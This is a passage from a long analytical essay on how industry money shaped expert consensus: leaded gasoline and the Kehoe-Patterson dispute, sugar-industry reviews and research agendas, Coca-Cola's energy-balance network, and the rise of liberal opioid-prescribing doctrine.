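A comparison group that is also contaminated with lead hides the effect of exposure. If city dwellers average 25 µg/dL and the supposedly unexposed villagers average 20, modern life seems to add only 5, even if both groups' levels would be below 1 without contamination. Needleman points out that the chemicals, instruments and air in Kehoe's laboratory also contained lead, which raised every reading.

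The balance between intake and excretion was weak evidence of safety. Suppose the body excretes a fixed fraction, k, of its lead each day. With a steady daily intake I, the amount in the body rises until excretion equals intake, which happens at I/k. Someone who takes in ten times as much lead ends up with ten times as much in the body, and intake and excretion still match. Kehoe could therefore have found balance at almost any steady exposure, including a harmful one.

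Kehoe's measurements also had a gap that mattered in a dispute about car exhaust. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from the late 1960s, the geochemist Clair Patterson objected that Kehoe had measured the lead in his subjects' food and excreta but not the lead they inhaled, and had assumed that they excreted all of it. By Patterson's figures, the body gets rid of about 95% of swallowed lead, whereas about 40% of inhaled lead enters the blood.

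Kehoe's threshold of 80 µg/dL rested on long experience with lead workers, and it was a fair guide to when a doctor would see colic, palsy or delirium. But Kehoe defined lead poisoning by those signs, so by definition anyone below the threshold was not poisoned, whatever subtler damage lead might be doing. Patterson called this reasoning circular and expected harm to increase gradually with dose. The margin was also thin, since the average American in the 1960s had about 25 µg/dL, nearly a third of the level Kehoe associated with outright illness.

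Critics were still expected to show harm first, and few people could try. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported that 20 children showed behaviour problems after having lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research support, then threatened a lawsuit when he declined, and the research did not continue.

### Why the silence was weak evidence

Kehoe was a serious scientist. When he began, leading specialists believed that people without industrial exposure had no lead in their bodies. Kehoe used more sensitive methods to show that they did, and other laboratories confirmed it. He was a leading figure in industrial medicine in the lead trades, where working conditions improved greatly. Even Patterson acknowledged the success in reducing poisoning among workers. Neither Nriagu nor Needleman accuses Kehoe of inventing data, and he may well have believed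 everything he said about lead.

His sincerity did not make up for the lack of a second laboratory. Finding subtle harm from lead required sensitive equipment, many subjects and years of salaries, and the industry was almost the only source of money for such work. Journals would have contained about as few reports of harm if lead was harmless at ordinary levels as if it was harmful but nobody independent could afford to look. The absence of dissent should therefore have changed a careful observer's opinion very little. The many doctors and officials who repeated the Kettering figures added no independent evidence, since they all relied on the same source.

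Some experts also kept their doubts private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied tetraethyl lead for Ethyl, wrote to a government official in 1925 that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". He asked the official to treat his remarks as confidential, so a survey of published opinions would have missed them.

Someone judging a consensus of this kind could ask who else had the means to discover that it was wrong. For lead, almost nobody else did until the 1960s. The first effective challenge came from a scientist who had built a laboratory for a different purpose.

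### Patterson's clean laboratory

Patterson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, had been measuring traces of lead in minerals and meteorites to determine the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he eventually worked in a sealed room with filtered air and purified water and chemicals. He realised that the contamination was a finding in its own right, and in September 1965 he published his conclusions in a medical journal, *Archives of Environmental Health*.

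Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in an uncontaminated world. According to Caltech's *Lead*, a summary published that October, he calculated that a city dweller absorbed about 20 micrograms a day from food and 10 from the air, compared with 1 and 0.004 under natural conditions. He inferred the natural figures from the behaviour of similar metals, such as barium and calcium, because nobody had yet measured lead in uncontaminated people. Patterson had more direct evidence of where the modern lead came from. The lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mixture of isotopes, which differed from the mixture in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

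Later measurements supported the inference. In Greenland, where each year's snow forms a layer that can be dated, Patterson and his colleagues found about 500 times the natural level of lead in recent snow. The concentration had tripled in the two decades after 1940. Kehoe's villagers and factory workers had similar lead levels because both groups were contaminated.

None of this proved that ordinary exposure made people ill. Patterson wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", but he inferred this from how far blood lead had risen above natural levels and how close it was to the levels that cause outright poisoning. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, but he still recommended publication, partly so that others could refute it.

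Patterson later told Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered to support research that would produce results favourable to the company. Patterson responded by lecturing them on how future scientists would show that Ethyl was poisoning people. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew its contract with him, he lost a substantial contract with the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. He found other funding and continued his work. This is mostly Patterson's own account, and the timing does not establish why each funder withdrew. It does show that oil money had supported the industry's most damaging critic without making him compliant.

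### The Senate hearings and the Academy

In June 1966, Kehoe told Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution that there was no evidence of danger and that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite the growth in traffic. Needleman attributes the apparent lack of increase to sampling, because the early measurements included more industrial sites than the later ones. Patterson told the senators that figures from a separate national network, printed on the back of the same page of data, showed lead rising in the city. When Muskie asked whether medical opinion agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as he was. He added that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", which was probably true because the industry had been paying for the research.

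Patterson also attacked the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry on a joint survey of three cities, published in 1965, which had found no cause for alarm. After he appealed to the governor of California, the state's health department, which had taken part in the survey, re-examined the same measurements. It reported in 1967 that leaded gasoline was the source of lead in city air and had raised the levels in residents' blood.

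Official consensus changed more slowly. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a review from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy named Kehoe a consultant and assigned two important sections to a DuPont scientist who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless. It left out Patterson and several other researchers who were worried about lead, apparently regarding at least two of them as disruptive. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels, and the industry publicised it as a vindication. To judge its reliability, readers who trusted the Academy would have needed to know who wrote each chapter. Patterson did serve on a second committee, whose 1980 report included his dissent as a full chapter.

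### Needleman's study of children's teeth

By then Needleman had found a way to test Kehoe's threshold in children who had never been diagnosed with lead poisoning. A blood sample mainly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years. Needleman's team collected baby teeth from schoolchildren and compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) reported that the high-lead group scored significantly lower on a standard intelligence test, especially its verbal parts, and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the team examined explained the differences.

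Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels. The public health blog The Pump Handle notes that children with high lead levels did worse on nine of the eleven items. The study was observational, so some unmeasured difference between the families could have contributed to the result, but researchers in other countries later found similar results.

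In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. An EPA advisory panel eventually dismissed the charge. A second accusation led to a National Institutes of Health inquiry in 1991, which, according to Kovarik, was suggested by a law firm that represented Ethyl. Needleman was cleared again, but he thought the ordeal would frighten younger scientists away from studying commercial products. If he was right, such accusations can reduce future dissent even when they fail.

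### The phase-out

Leaded gasoline was already in decline in the United States when Needleman published, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers had chosen converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer had a reason to defend the additive.

The EPA also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in gasoline. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976. It held that the law was precautionary and that the agency could act without proof of actual harm. Critics of leaded gasoline therefore no longer had to meet Kehoe's standard, half a century after the Washington conference.

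Lead in gasoline fell from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon in 1973 to a limit of 0.1 in 1986. Over roughly that period and the following decade, average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 µg/dL to 3.6. If people's lead levels had been essentially natural, as Kehoe had taught, they would not have fallen so far when refiners and manufacturers stopped adding lead to their products.

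Other countries took longer. NRDC's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe* describes an international partnership that began in 2002 and worked first in sub-Saharan Africa. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, nearly a century after the discovery in Dayton.

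## Paying for reviews and steering topics in sugar research

The makers of leaded gasoline could shape medical opinion because almost nobody else paid to study lead. Sugar producers, by contrast, could fund only a small part of the research on diet, because governments, universities and rival food industries funded it too. The producers' trade body, the Sugar Research Foundation, used some of their money to have respected scientists review other people's studies, and some to influence which questions researchers studied next.

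### The 1967 reviews

In the 1960s the British nutritionist John Yudkin argued that sugar was a cause of heart disease, while his American opponent Ancel Keys blamed fat. A two-part review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 firmly blamed fat. Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare wrote it at Harvard, where Stare chaired the nutrition department. They did not tell readers that the Sugar Research Foundation had commissioned the review.

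Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reconstructed the arrangement from letters in public archives and published their account in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in September 2016. UCSF announced it in a press release, *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016). The foundation paid $6,500, or about $49,000 in 2016 dollars. John Hickson, its vice president of research, told the Harvard group he was particularly interested in the claims against sugar and supplied articles for them to cover. In 1966 Hegsted explained that the work was late because a group in Iowa kept publishing new evidence against sugar, and the Harvard group had to rework a section "in rebuttal" after each paper. Hickson saw drafts and replied that this was "quite what we had in mind".

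According to the 2016 paper, the reviewers held the evidence on sugar and the evidence on fat to different standards. They discounted population studies linking sugar to heart disease because too many other factors could explain the link, and experiments because the diets were unlike anything people normally ate. For fat, they relied on the same kind of population studies and said little about how those had been done. They concluded that there was "no doubt" that the remedy was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

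A reader would struggle to notice this, because each criticism of a sugar study may be fair. Suppose 20 studies implicate sugar and 20 implicate fat, and 14 in each group share the same weakness. A reviewer who excludes the weak studies only from the first group will report six studies against sugar and 20 against fat, without misdescribing any of them. Anyone could detect the bias by applying each objection to the studies on the other side, but they would have to read the studies, which people use reviews to avoid.

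Reviews are also cheap. This one cost the foundation less than a quarter of what it later spent on a single rat experiment.

### Whether the money changed the conclusion

The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, argued that Kearns and her co-authors had taken the comparison with tobacco too far. Their main point is about the order of events, as described in *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. Before the review, Hegsted's group had finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry then learned of the findings and paid the same scientists to review the literature and elaborate on their theories.

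The historians also pointed out that nearly everyone in nutrition took industry money then, including supporters of the sugar theory, and that journals did not yet require authors to disclose it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* began requiring disclosure in 1984. The case against fat had independent support from metabolic research and from the Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades. By the time the review appeared, the American Heart Association had advised all Americans to limit saturated fat, while the sugar theory had few expert supporters.

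In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz (2018) replied that a double standard is still a double standard, whatever the decade, and that Hegsted's earlier beliefs and willingness to displease the dairy industry did not bear on whether the review was biased. They also said they had not concluded that the review meaningfully changed dietary science or policy, only that its sponsorship, together with other evidence, suggested the industry might have a long history of influence.

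In the same issue, Johns and Oppenheimer replied that the group had been much bolder in interviews. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* quotes Glantz as saying that the review had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades". Johns and Oppenheimer added that reviews in the 1960s usually mixed published findings with the writer's opinions, so they would have expected the Harvard group's views to influence its review.

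The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kearns and colleagues are right that the review was uneven even if Hegsted was sincere. But his earlier views matter a great deal to whether the sugar money caused the unevenness, and the dairy study is good evidence that he would have written something similar without the money. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 paper that there was no direct evidence that the foundation wrote or changed the manuscript.

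The letters show that the foundation had a commercial purpose, paid for the review, followed its progress and liked the result, but they cannot show that nutrition science would otherwise have reached a different conclusion. The American Heart Association's earlier advice suggests that the field would have reached the same conclusion anyway, at least about fat. It is harder to say whether researchers would have taken sugar more seriously as a second cause.

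The foundation could choose a scientist who already agreed with it, as the cigarette companies did when they hired Clarence Cook Little, so the review deserves less weight than its authors' standing would suggest. Hegsted's dairy study deserves more weight because he reported a result his sponsor did not want.

*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) slightly complicates the historians' sequence. It reports that the foundation had been funding Stare since 1944, initially for work on tooth decay, so the Harvard department had already received sugar money when Hickson approached it. The industry used the method again in the 1970s. *In defense of sugar* describes how Amstar, the largest sugar manufacturer, recruited Stare to an advisory council early in that decade as the industry prepared "Sugar in the Diet of Man", a purportedly independent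 series of reviews that appeared in 1975.

### The rat study that ended early

A sponsor can also influence a field by deciding which studies to start and which to finish. In the 1960s, scientists disagreed about whether sugar raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, more than starch did. Hickson suspected that gut bacteria might explain the conflicting results. The foundation paid W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham, in England, $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970 to compare ordinary rats with rats raised free of bacteria. It funded this rat study even though the review it had just paid for had found animal experiments of little value in judging whether sugar harmed the heart.

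*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs what happened to this study, known as Project 259. In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. He needed 12 more weeks of funding to give the same rats bacteria and see whether their triglycerides rose, which would show that bacteria were responsible. In September Hickson told sugar executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation let the money run out after 27 months. At the project's average rate of spending, the extra weeks would have cost about $3,000. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

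An earlier side result may have alarmed the industry more. Rats fed sugar had less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase in their urine than rats on ordinary feed, and other scientists had associated that enzyme with bladder cancer. In October 1969 the US government had withdrawn cyclamates, a rival group of sweeteners, from its list of safe foods because rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours. Kearns and colleagues think sugar would have come under similar scrutiny if the foundation had disclosed Pover's result. They may be right, but the result was weak evidence of a cancer risk, because Pover had measured an enzyme inhibitor, not tumours, and the ordinary feed contained cereals, soybean and fish meal, so it differed from the sugar diet in many ways.

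The Sugar Association, a trade group, gave a different explanation for the study's end in *Sugar Association Responds to Bogus Sugar "Study" Claims* (2017). It said that the study was late and over budget and had overlapped with the foundation's reorganisation, and that a plan for the British Nutrition Foundation to take over the funding fell through for unknown reasons. Some of this fits the older record, which shows that Pover's equipment arrived late and that he hoped to find another sponsor. The reorganisation is a weaker excuse, because the foundation had formally become the International Sugar Research Foundation in July 1968, two years before it stopped funding him.

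Kearns and colleagues concede that they don't know why nothing was published. Pover may not have found the money to finish the work, or may have finished it and been unable to publish it. When the foundation stopped paying, it knew the results so far were commercially unwelcome, and Pover had no new sponsor, but the foundation's motive for stopping remains an inference.

### The national tooth decay programme

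The foundation could less easily dispute the science on teeth. In its 1950 annual report, it accepted that there was evidence against sugar and said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". In 1966, the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade, which gave the foundation reason to care which methods the government would study.

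In the late 1960s the foundation helped fund a project in England on an enzyme to break up dental plaque and a vaccine against tooth decay. Chocolate and confectionery makers paid for most of the work. In June 1969 a dental professor whom the foundation had invited to speak was sceptical of both ideas. The foundation still promoted them in a report on research priorities that it sent to the institute later that year.

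By then the foundation had unusually good access to the institute. In October 1969 the institute's nine-member steering committee met to discuss priorities. That month the foundation convened its own expert panel, which included eight of the nine committee members. The only one not on the panel was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had helped to single out sucrose, or table sugar, as especially bad for teeth.

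*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compares the foundation's report line by line with the institute's first call for research proposals, issued in 1971. The institute copied or closely paraphrased 78% of the foundation's text. The reused text made up 40% of the call's lines on research priorities (110 of 274).

These figures measure shared wording, not the share of decisions that the industry controlled. In September 1969, before the foundation submitted anything, the institute's scientific director for in-house research had told a foundation symposium that cutting sugar consumption was impractical as a public health measure. The institute's committee chose much the same priorities that October. Most of its members also sat on the foundation's panel, so some of the shared text may have originated with the government scientists. The industry had found officials who already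 favored its position, much as it had at Harvard, and helped them write the plan.

The clearest omission was a standard test of how much decay different foods cause. The foundation's own panel had recommended studying this, but the foundation left it off its list of major approaches. Scientists at the institute's March 1970 workshop disagreed about which test was best, but nobody argued against developing one. The 1971 call still did not include such a test.

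Among the programme's other choices, fluoride treatments and sealants worked, and by 1980 decay in American children had fallen by more than 30%, although 64% still had some. The plaque enzyme failed in human trials. The institute did not begin developing a standard food test until 1977. Federal agencies' proposals to limit advertising and selling decay-causing foods to children failed mainly because of industry lobbying, but the lack of an agreed test also hurt them.

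Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only one or two small grants to study how much different foods cause tooth decay, and that no American group could afford to do much work on the subject. Anyone who followed dental experts in the 1970s would therefore have received sound advice about fluoride but very little about which snacks did the most damage. Checking who funded each published paper would not have revealed this gap, because the research had never been done.

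### Coca-Cola and energy balance

In 2014, Coca-Cola tried to shift the main question about obesity toward exercise. Rhona Applebaum, its chief health and science officer, emailed a small group of academics a proposal for a Global Energy Balance Network. Energy balance, the relation between the calories people consume and burn, is a real and useful concept, but it let the company talk about exercise when governments were considering taxes on sugary drinks.

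US Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained the proposal through a public records request, and Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018) published extracts in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community*. Coca-Cola's staff described a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" and saw the science of energy balance as a weapon in that war. The network would "change the conversation", seek seats for its scholars on government panels and run a campaign "akin to a political campaign", while appearing to be an "honest broker". Applebaum wrote to two of the academics that the company needed to be "hands-off" as the network started. Coca-Cola spent $1.5 million on the network. The *New York Times* reported the funding in August 2015, and the network closed that year.

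The proposal is much better evidence of intent than anything in the sugar letters, because the company set out its strategy in advance. We learn less from it about the scientists, who may have believed in the importance of exercise long before Coca-Cola approached them. One of them went further and said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity.

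Coca-Cola also used conferences to choose topics. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* describes its $100,000 donation to a 2012 congress on physical activity, which came with two panels. Applebaum told scientists that the company did not help design the panels "other than suggesting a topic area". The company denied even that much involvement in talking points for its sponsored researchers. But *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* cites emails in which Applebaum discussed which topics the researchers should present in 2012 and 2014.

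After the network's exposure, Coca-Cola and several of its subsidiaries published lists of the researchers they had supported. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, compared these lists with the funding statements in journal articles. Only 42 of the 907 authors they identified on papers with Coca-Cola funding were listed, though this exaggerates the gap because a grant usually goes to one or two of a paper's authors. Still, 152 of the papers had no listed author at all. The research they examined emphasised physical activity and energy balance, and largely ignored diet's role in obesity.

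### The dispute over ultraprocessed food

Food companies still spend heavily on research. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026) notes that the industry-financed beef and pork programmes in the United States devote up to a quarter of their annual funding to research. A study published in October 2026 examines who joins a debate, which is a separate matter from statistics on how such money affects results.

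Governments that want to restrict ultraprocessed foods first have to define them, and most start from NOVA, a Brazilian system that sorts foods by how much they have been processed. Erica LaFata of the Oregon Research Institute and colleagues looked up who had written papers criticising NOVA. The Examination's *Nine in ten research papers disputing definition of ultraprocessed foods* (2026) reported that 91% of the papers had at least one author with financial ties to the food industry. More than two-thirds of the time, authors with such ties had not disclosed them, although journals often let authors decide whether a past affiliation counts. A leading food industry group has cited some papers by authors with industry ties in comments opposing a US definition.

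The 91% figure is less informative than it looks, because it counts a paper if even one author has an industry tie. If 30% of all nutrition researchers had such ties and teams formed at random, 88% of papers with six authors would include at least one researcher with a tie. We would need the same figure for papers that defend NOVA to tell whether its critics are unusual. Lindsey Smith Taillie, a University of North Carolina professor who supports regulating these foods, thinks readers should give the criticisms less weight because of the ties, but accepts that some are valid. For instance, anyone can check that cheese and bacon are hard to classify under NOVA, whoever raised the problem.

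## Building professional agreement on opioid prescribing

The sugar producers paid for individual reviews and panels. Makers of opioid painkillers, such as morphine and oxycodone, funded many of the people and institutions that tell doctors what other doctors think, including lecturers, training courses, specialist societies, patient groups, the body that accredits hospitals and the federation of state medical boards. By about 2000, doctors were routinely taught that patients who take opioids for pain rarely become addicted. They had some reason to believe this about short hospital treatment, but very little evidence about long-term use at home.

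### A letter and 38 patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Hershel Jick, who ran a drug-safety database at Boston University, and his assistant Jane Porter. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented new cases, or about one for every 3,000 patients given a narcotic. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

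The letter provides almost no evidence about patients who take oxycodone for years for back pain. Patients counted as treated after a single dose, and hospital staff controlled the supply. Jick told the *New York Times* in 2003 that the study had not followed patients after they left the hospital, so anyone who sought out pills after going home would have been counted as not addicted.

The other founding document, *Chronic use of opioid analgesics in non-malignant pain* (1986), did concern long-term use. In it, Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley, pain specialists at a New York cancer hospital, described 38 patients who took opioids for pain not caused by cancer. Half had been on the drugs for at least four years. Fourteen said their relief was inadequate, and few had improved much at work or socially. Drug use became a problem in two patients, both with a history of drug abuse.

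Two cases among 38 patients are consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. Doctors had also kept these patients on opioids, and such a group tends to leave out people who stopped because treatment went badly. The doses were low, with two-thirds of patients taking the equivalent of less than 20 milligrams of morphine a day and only four taking more than 40. A decade later, Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone. Taking one 80-milligram tablet every 12 hours is equivalent to about 240 milligrams of morphine a day.

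Researchers have cited this paper more than 500 times, according to *Shifting interpretations in evidence and guidance in pain and opioids research* (2022).

### How later papers used the letter

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 papers that had cited Porter and Jick's letter by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each paper presented the letter. Of the 608 papers, 439 (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters that the same journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

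Some authors claimed much more than the letter did. CBS News quotes one who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2001 *Time* magazine called the letter a "landmark study". Many of these writers had probably never seen it, because the journal didn't put its full archive online until 2010 and the title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", seemed to be all they needed.

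When a doctor read the claim in ten articles, all ten often relied on the same letter. Most of the citing authors were what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, meaning they would have accepted the claim whether or not it was true. Copying errors continued after the doctrine was abandoned. *The opioid epidemic*, a review that presents the letter as a source of false reassurance, says the letter's four patients had addiction "after leaving the hospital", although nobody had checked for addiction after discharge.

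Experts disagree about how much harm the letter did. Leung and colleagues believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing prescribers' fears. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker, a physician at Yale, thought the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect. The timing supports Becker, because citations rose considerably only after OxyContin's introduction in 1995, when Purdue had a reason to circulate the claim. The company trained its sales representatives to tell doctors, citing the letter, that the risk of addiction was below 1%. Jick told NPR Illinois (2017) that none of his nearly 400 other papers on drug safety had ended up in such a "bizarre and unhealthy situation".

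### Key opinion leaders and paid teaching

A key opinion leader is a respected professional whom a company pays to speak, write or advise in its field. Portenoy became the best known in pain medicine. He had reached his view ten years before OxyContin went on sale, so the companies did not have to persuade him. Nor did the cigarette makers have to persuade Clarence Cook Little when they hired him.

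Portenoy was fairly careful in his scholarly writing. In a 1996 review, *Opioid therapy for chronic nonmalignant pain*, he called the published literature "very limited" and argued that a "subpopulation" of patients could do well on opioids. He was less careful in lectures. In 2012 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that, by the standards of that year, he had taught misinformation about opioids.

*Findings from the Investigation of Opioid Manufacturers' Financial Relationships* (Grassley and Wyden, 2020) describes a business plan in which the drugmaker Endo proposed having pain specialists talk to ordinary doctors about its opioid Opana ER. One of the two physicians named in the plan, Bill McCarberg, received more than $700,000 from drug companies after 1998, including tens of thousands of dollars while he headed the American Academy of Pain Medicine.

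Companies also paid for teaching on a large scale. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that Purdue had funded more than 20,000 pain-related educational programmes since 1996, directly or through grants. Some were all-expenses-paid conferences at resorts, where the company recruited and trained speakers. The lecturers could be sincere, but doctors who doubted the doctrine had no comparable sponsor.

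The doctrine soon became part of ordinary medical teaching. In *Safe use of opioids in chronic noncancer pain*, published in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, Dews (2004) wrote that many physicians avoided opioids because of "misconceptions or fears" about their effectiveness and the risk of addiction. She also advised screening patients carefully for addiction risk. A year earlier, a Food and Drug Administration spokesperson had said that the risk of addiction in chronic pain patients "has not been well studied".

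### The 1996 consensus statement

In the summer of 1996, the American Academy of Pain Medicine and the American Pain Society approved a joint statement, *The Use of Opioids for the Treatment of Chronic Pain*. The societies noted that the country had no consensus on treating chronic non-cancer pain, and that state legislatures and medical boards were rewriting their rules. They wanted to provide that consensus before the new rules were settled.

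The societies told doctors and regulators that several common beliefs needed correcting:

- Addiction: studies indicated that the risk of new addiction was low when patients took opioids for pain.
- Slowed breathing, the usual cause of death in an opioid overdose: it tended to be short-lived and generally affected only patients new to the drugs.
- Tolerance, the need for larger doses to get the same relief: it had not proved a common obstacle to long-term use.
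- Dose: most opioids did not appear to have an "arbitrary upper dosage limit".

The four-page statement has no references, so readers could not tell which studies the societies meant. Portenoy, who had just called the literature very limited, was the committee's only consultant. Its chairman, David Haddox, was a paid speaker for Purdue at the time, according to later lawsuits, and he afterwards became an executive there.

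The statement also contains sensible advice that its critics often leave out. The societies warned against reading the statement as support for imprudent prescribing, and called for a complete assessment before any trial of opioids, regular reviews and attention to any decline in the patient's functioning. A doctor who did all of this would have identified many patients who were developing problems. But few busy family doctors could do it all, and a sales representative could quote the reassuring sentences without this advice.

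### Pseudoaddiction

Doctors who accepted that addiction was rare still saw patients who begged for early refills or exaggerated their pain. In 1989 Haddox and the physician David Weissman had offered an explanation they called pseudoaddiction, in which the patient behaves like an addict because the doctor is not giving enough medicine. *Looking Back, Moving Forward in Pain Medicine* points out that they introduced the term in a note about one patient, whose behaviour improved on a larger dose.

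The idea of pseudoaddiction is plausible, since anyone in severe pain will ask for relief, but the test for it is weak. In 2001 the two pain societies and the American Society of Addiction Medicine published joint definitions in which a pseudoaddicted patient's drug-seeking behaviour stops once the pain is under control. But an addicted patient will often stop asking too, at least for a while, after getting a larger dose. Suppose 90% of undertreated patients and 80% of addicted ones settle down on a larger dose. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the doctor has learned almost nothing and has raised the dose of a patient who may be addicted. Doctors who accepted the concept could take drug-seeking, the main warning sign against the doctrine, as a reason to prescribe more.

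In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) found the term in 224 articles published by 2014. Only 18 of these developed or questioned the idea, and none tested it empirically. Twelve of the 18 favoured it, including all four that acknowledged drug company funding. The lack of any empirical test in 25 years is more telling than this funding pattern, which could be chance. If the four funded articles had been spread at random among the 18, all four would have been favourable about 16% of the time.

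### Hospitals, patient groups and medical boards

In the mid-1990s the American Pain Society began a campaign to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", after pulse, temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery* credits the idea to the physician James Campbell. Nurses can measure the other four, but they have to ask patients to rate their pain, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced standards requiring hospitals to assess pain, and *Management of pain in the cancer patient* lists these among the causes of the steep rise in prescribing. In 2006 researchers reported that routine scoring had not improved the quality of pain treatment at one Veterans Affairs clinic.

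The Joint Commission also used money from several drug companies to publish teaching materials on pain. In its guide, it told clinicians there was "no evidence that addiction is a significant issue" when people receive opioids for pain, though there was little evidence either way.

Grassley and Wyden, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, identified about $65 million in payments from opioid makers and related companies to tax-exempt groups. Some of the largest or most important were these:

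| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | American Pain Foundation (patient group) | $3.6 million | 1997–2012 |
| Purdue | Center for Practical Bioethics | $3.6 million | 1997–2012 |
| Purdue | American Pain Society | $3 million | 1997–2012 |
| Purdue | Joint Commission | $2.1 million | mostly 2000–2002 |
| Endo | American Pain Foundation | $5.9 million | 1998–2012 |
| Endo | American Pain Society | $4.2 million | 1998–2012 |
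| Endo | American Academy of Pain Medicine | $1.3 million | 1998–2012 |
| Purdue, Endo and Johnson & Johnson | Federation of State Medical Boards | about $1.3 million | 2007–2012 |

Most of this money arrived after the 1996 statement, so it cannot have bought the statement, but it did help the groups that held those views to grow and be heard. Some of the companies told the Associated Press that they had set no conditions on their gifts (*Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic*, 2018). That may well be true, since the groups already held these views.

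Purdue had a closer relationship with the American Pain Foundation, a patient group. The foundation's 1998 business plan included a goal to reduce the share of Americans who thought it was easy to become addicted to pain medicine. The foundation sent detailed progress reports to Richard Sackler, Purdue's president and a member of the family that owned it. In 2007 a Purdue official reviewed the foundation's draft talking points and suggested adding that there is a moral obligation to treat suffering, and a foundation employee added it. Americans who saw a patient group make this argument could not have known that a drug company had helped write it. Companies must now publicly report payments to doctors but not to patient groups. A bill described in the Nashua Telegraph's *Grassley, Hassan seek to shine light on opioid makers' financial conflicts* (2024) would extend the requirement to patient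 groups.

The Federation of State Medical Boards addressed doctors' fear of losing their licences in its 1998 model guidelines, which assured them that boards would not punish legitimate prescribing for pain. In 2004 the federation revised the policy to count undertreatment as inappropriate care, alongside overtreatment, so doctors also had a reason to worry about prescribing too little. The federation stopped accepting drug company money after the Senate began asking about it in 2012.

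In 2001 a cautious doctor looking for a second opinion on prescribing opioids could have consulted two specialist societies, the hospital accreditor, a national patient group and perhaps the state medical board. All would have given roughly the same answer. But they shared sponsors and in some cases people, and they relied on the same few papers.

### The World Health Organization

In 1986 the World Health Organization published a "pain ladder", a scheme in which doctors move from mild painkillers to strong opioids as needed. It was meant for cancer pain, but *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* notes that doctors gradually applied it to other chronic pain. In guidance issued in 2011, the organization told governments there was no need to fear accidental death or dependence if doctors prescribed opioids at established doses. A 2012 guideline covered persisting pain in children.

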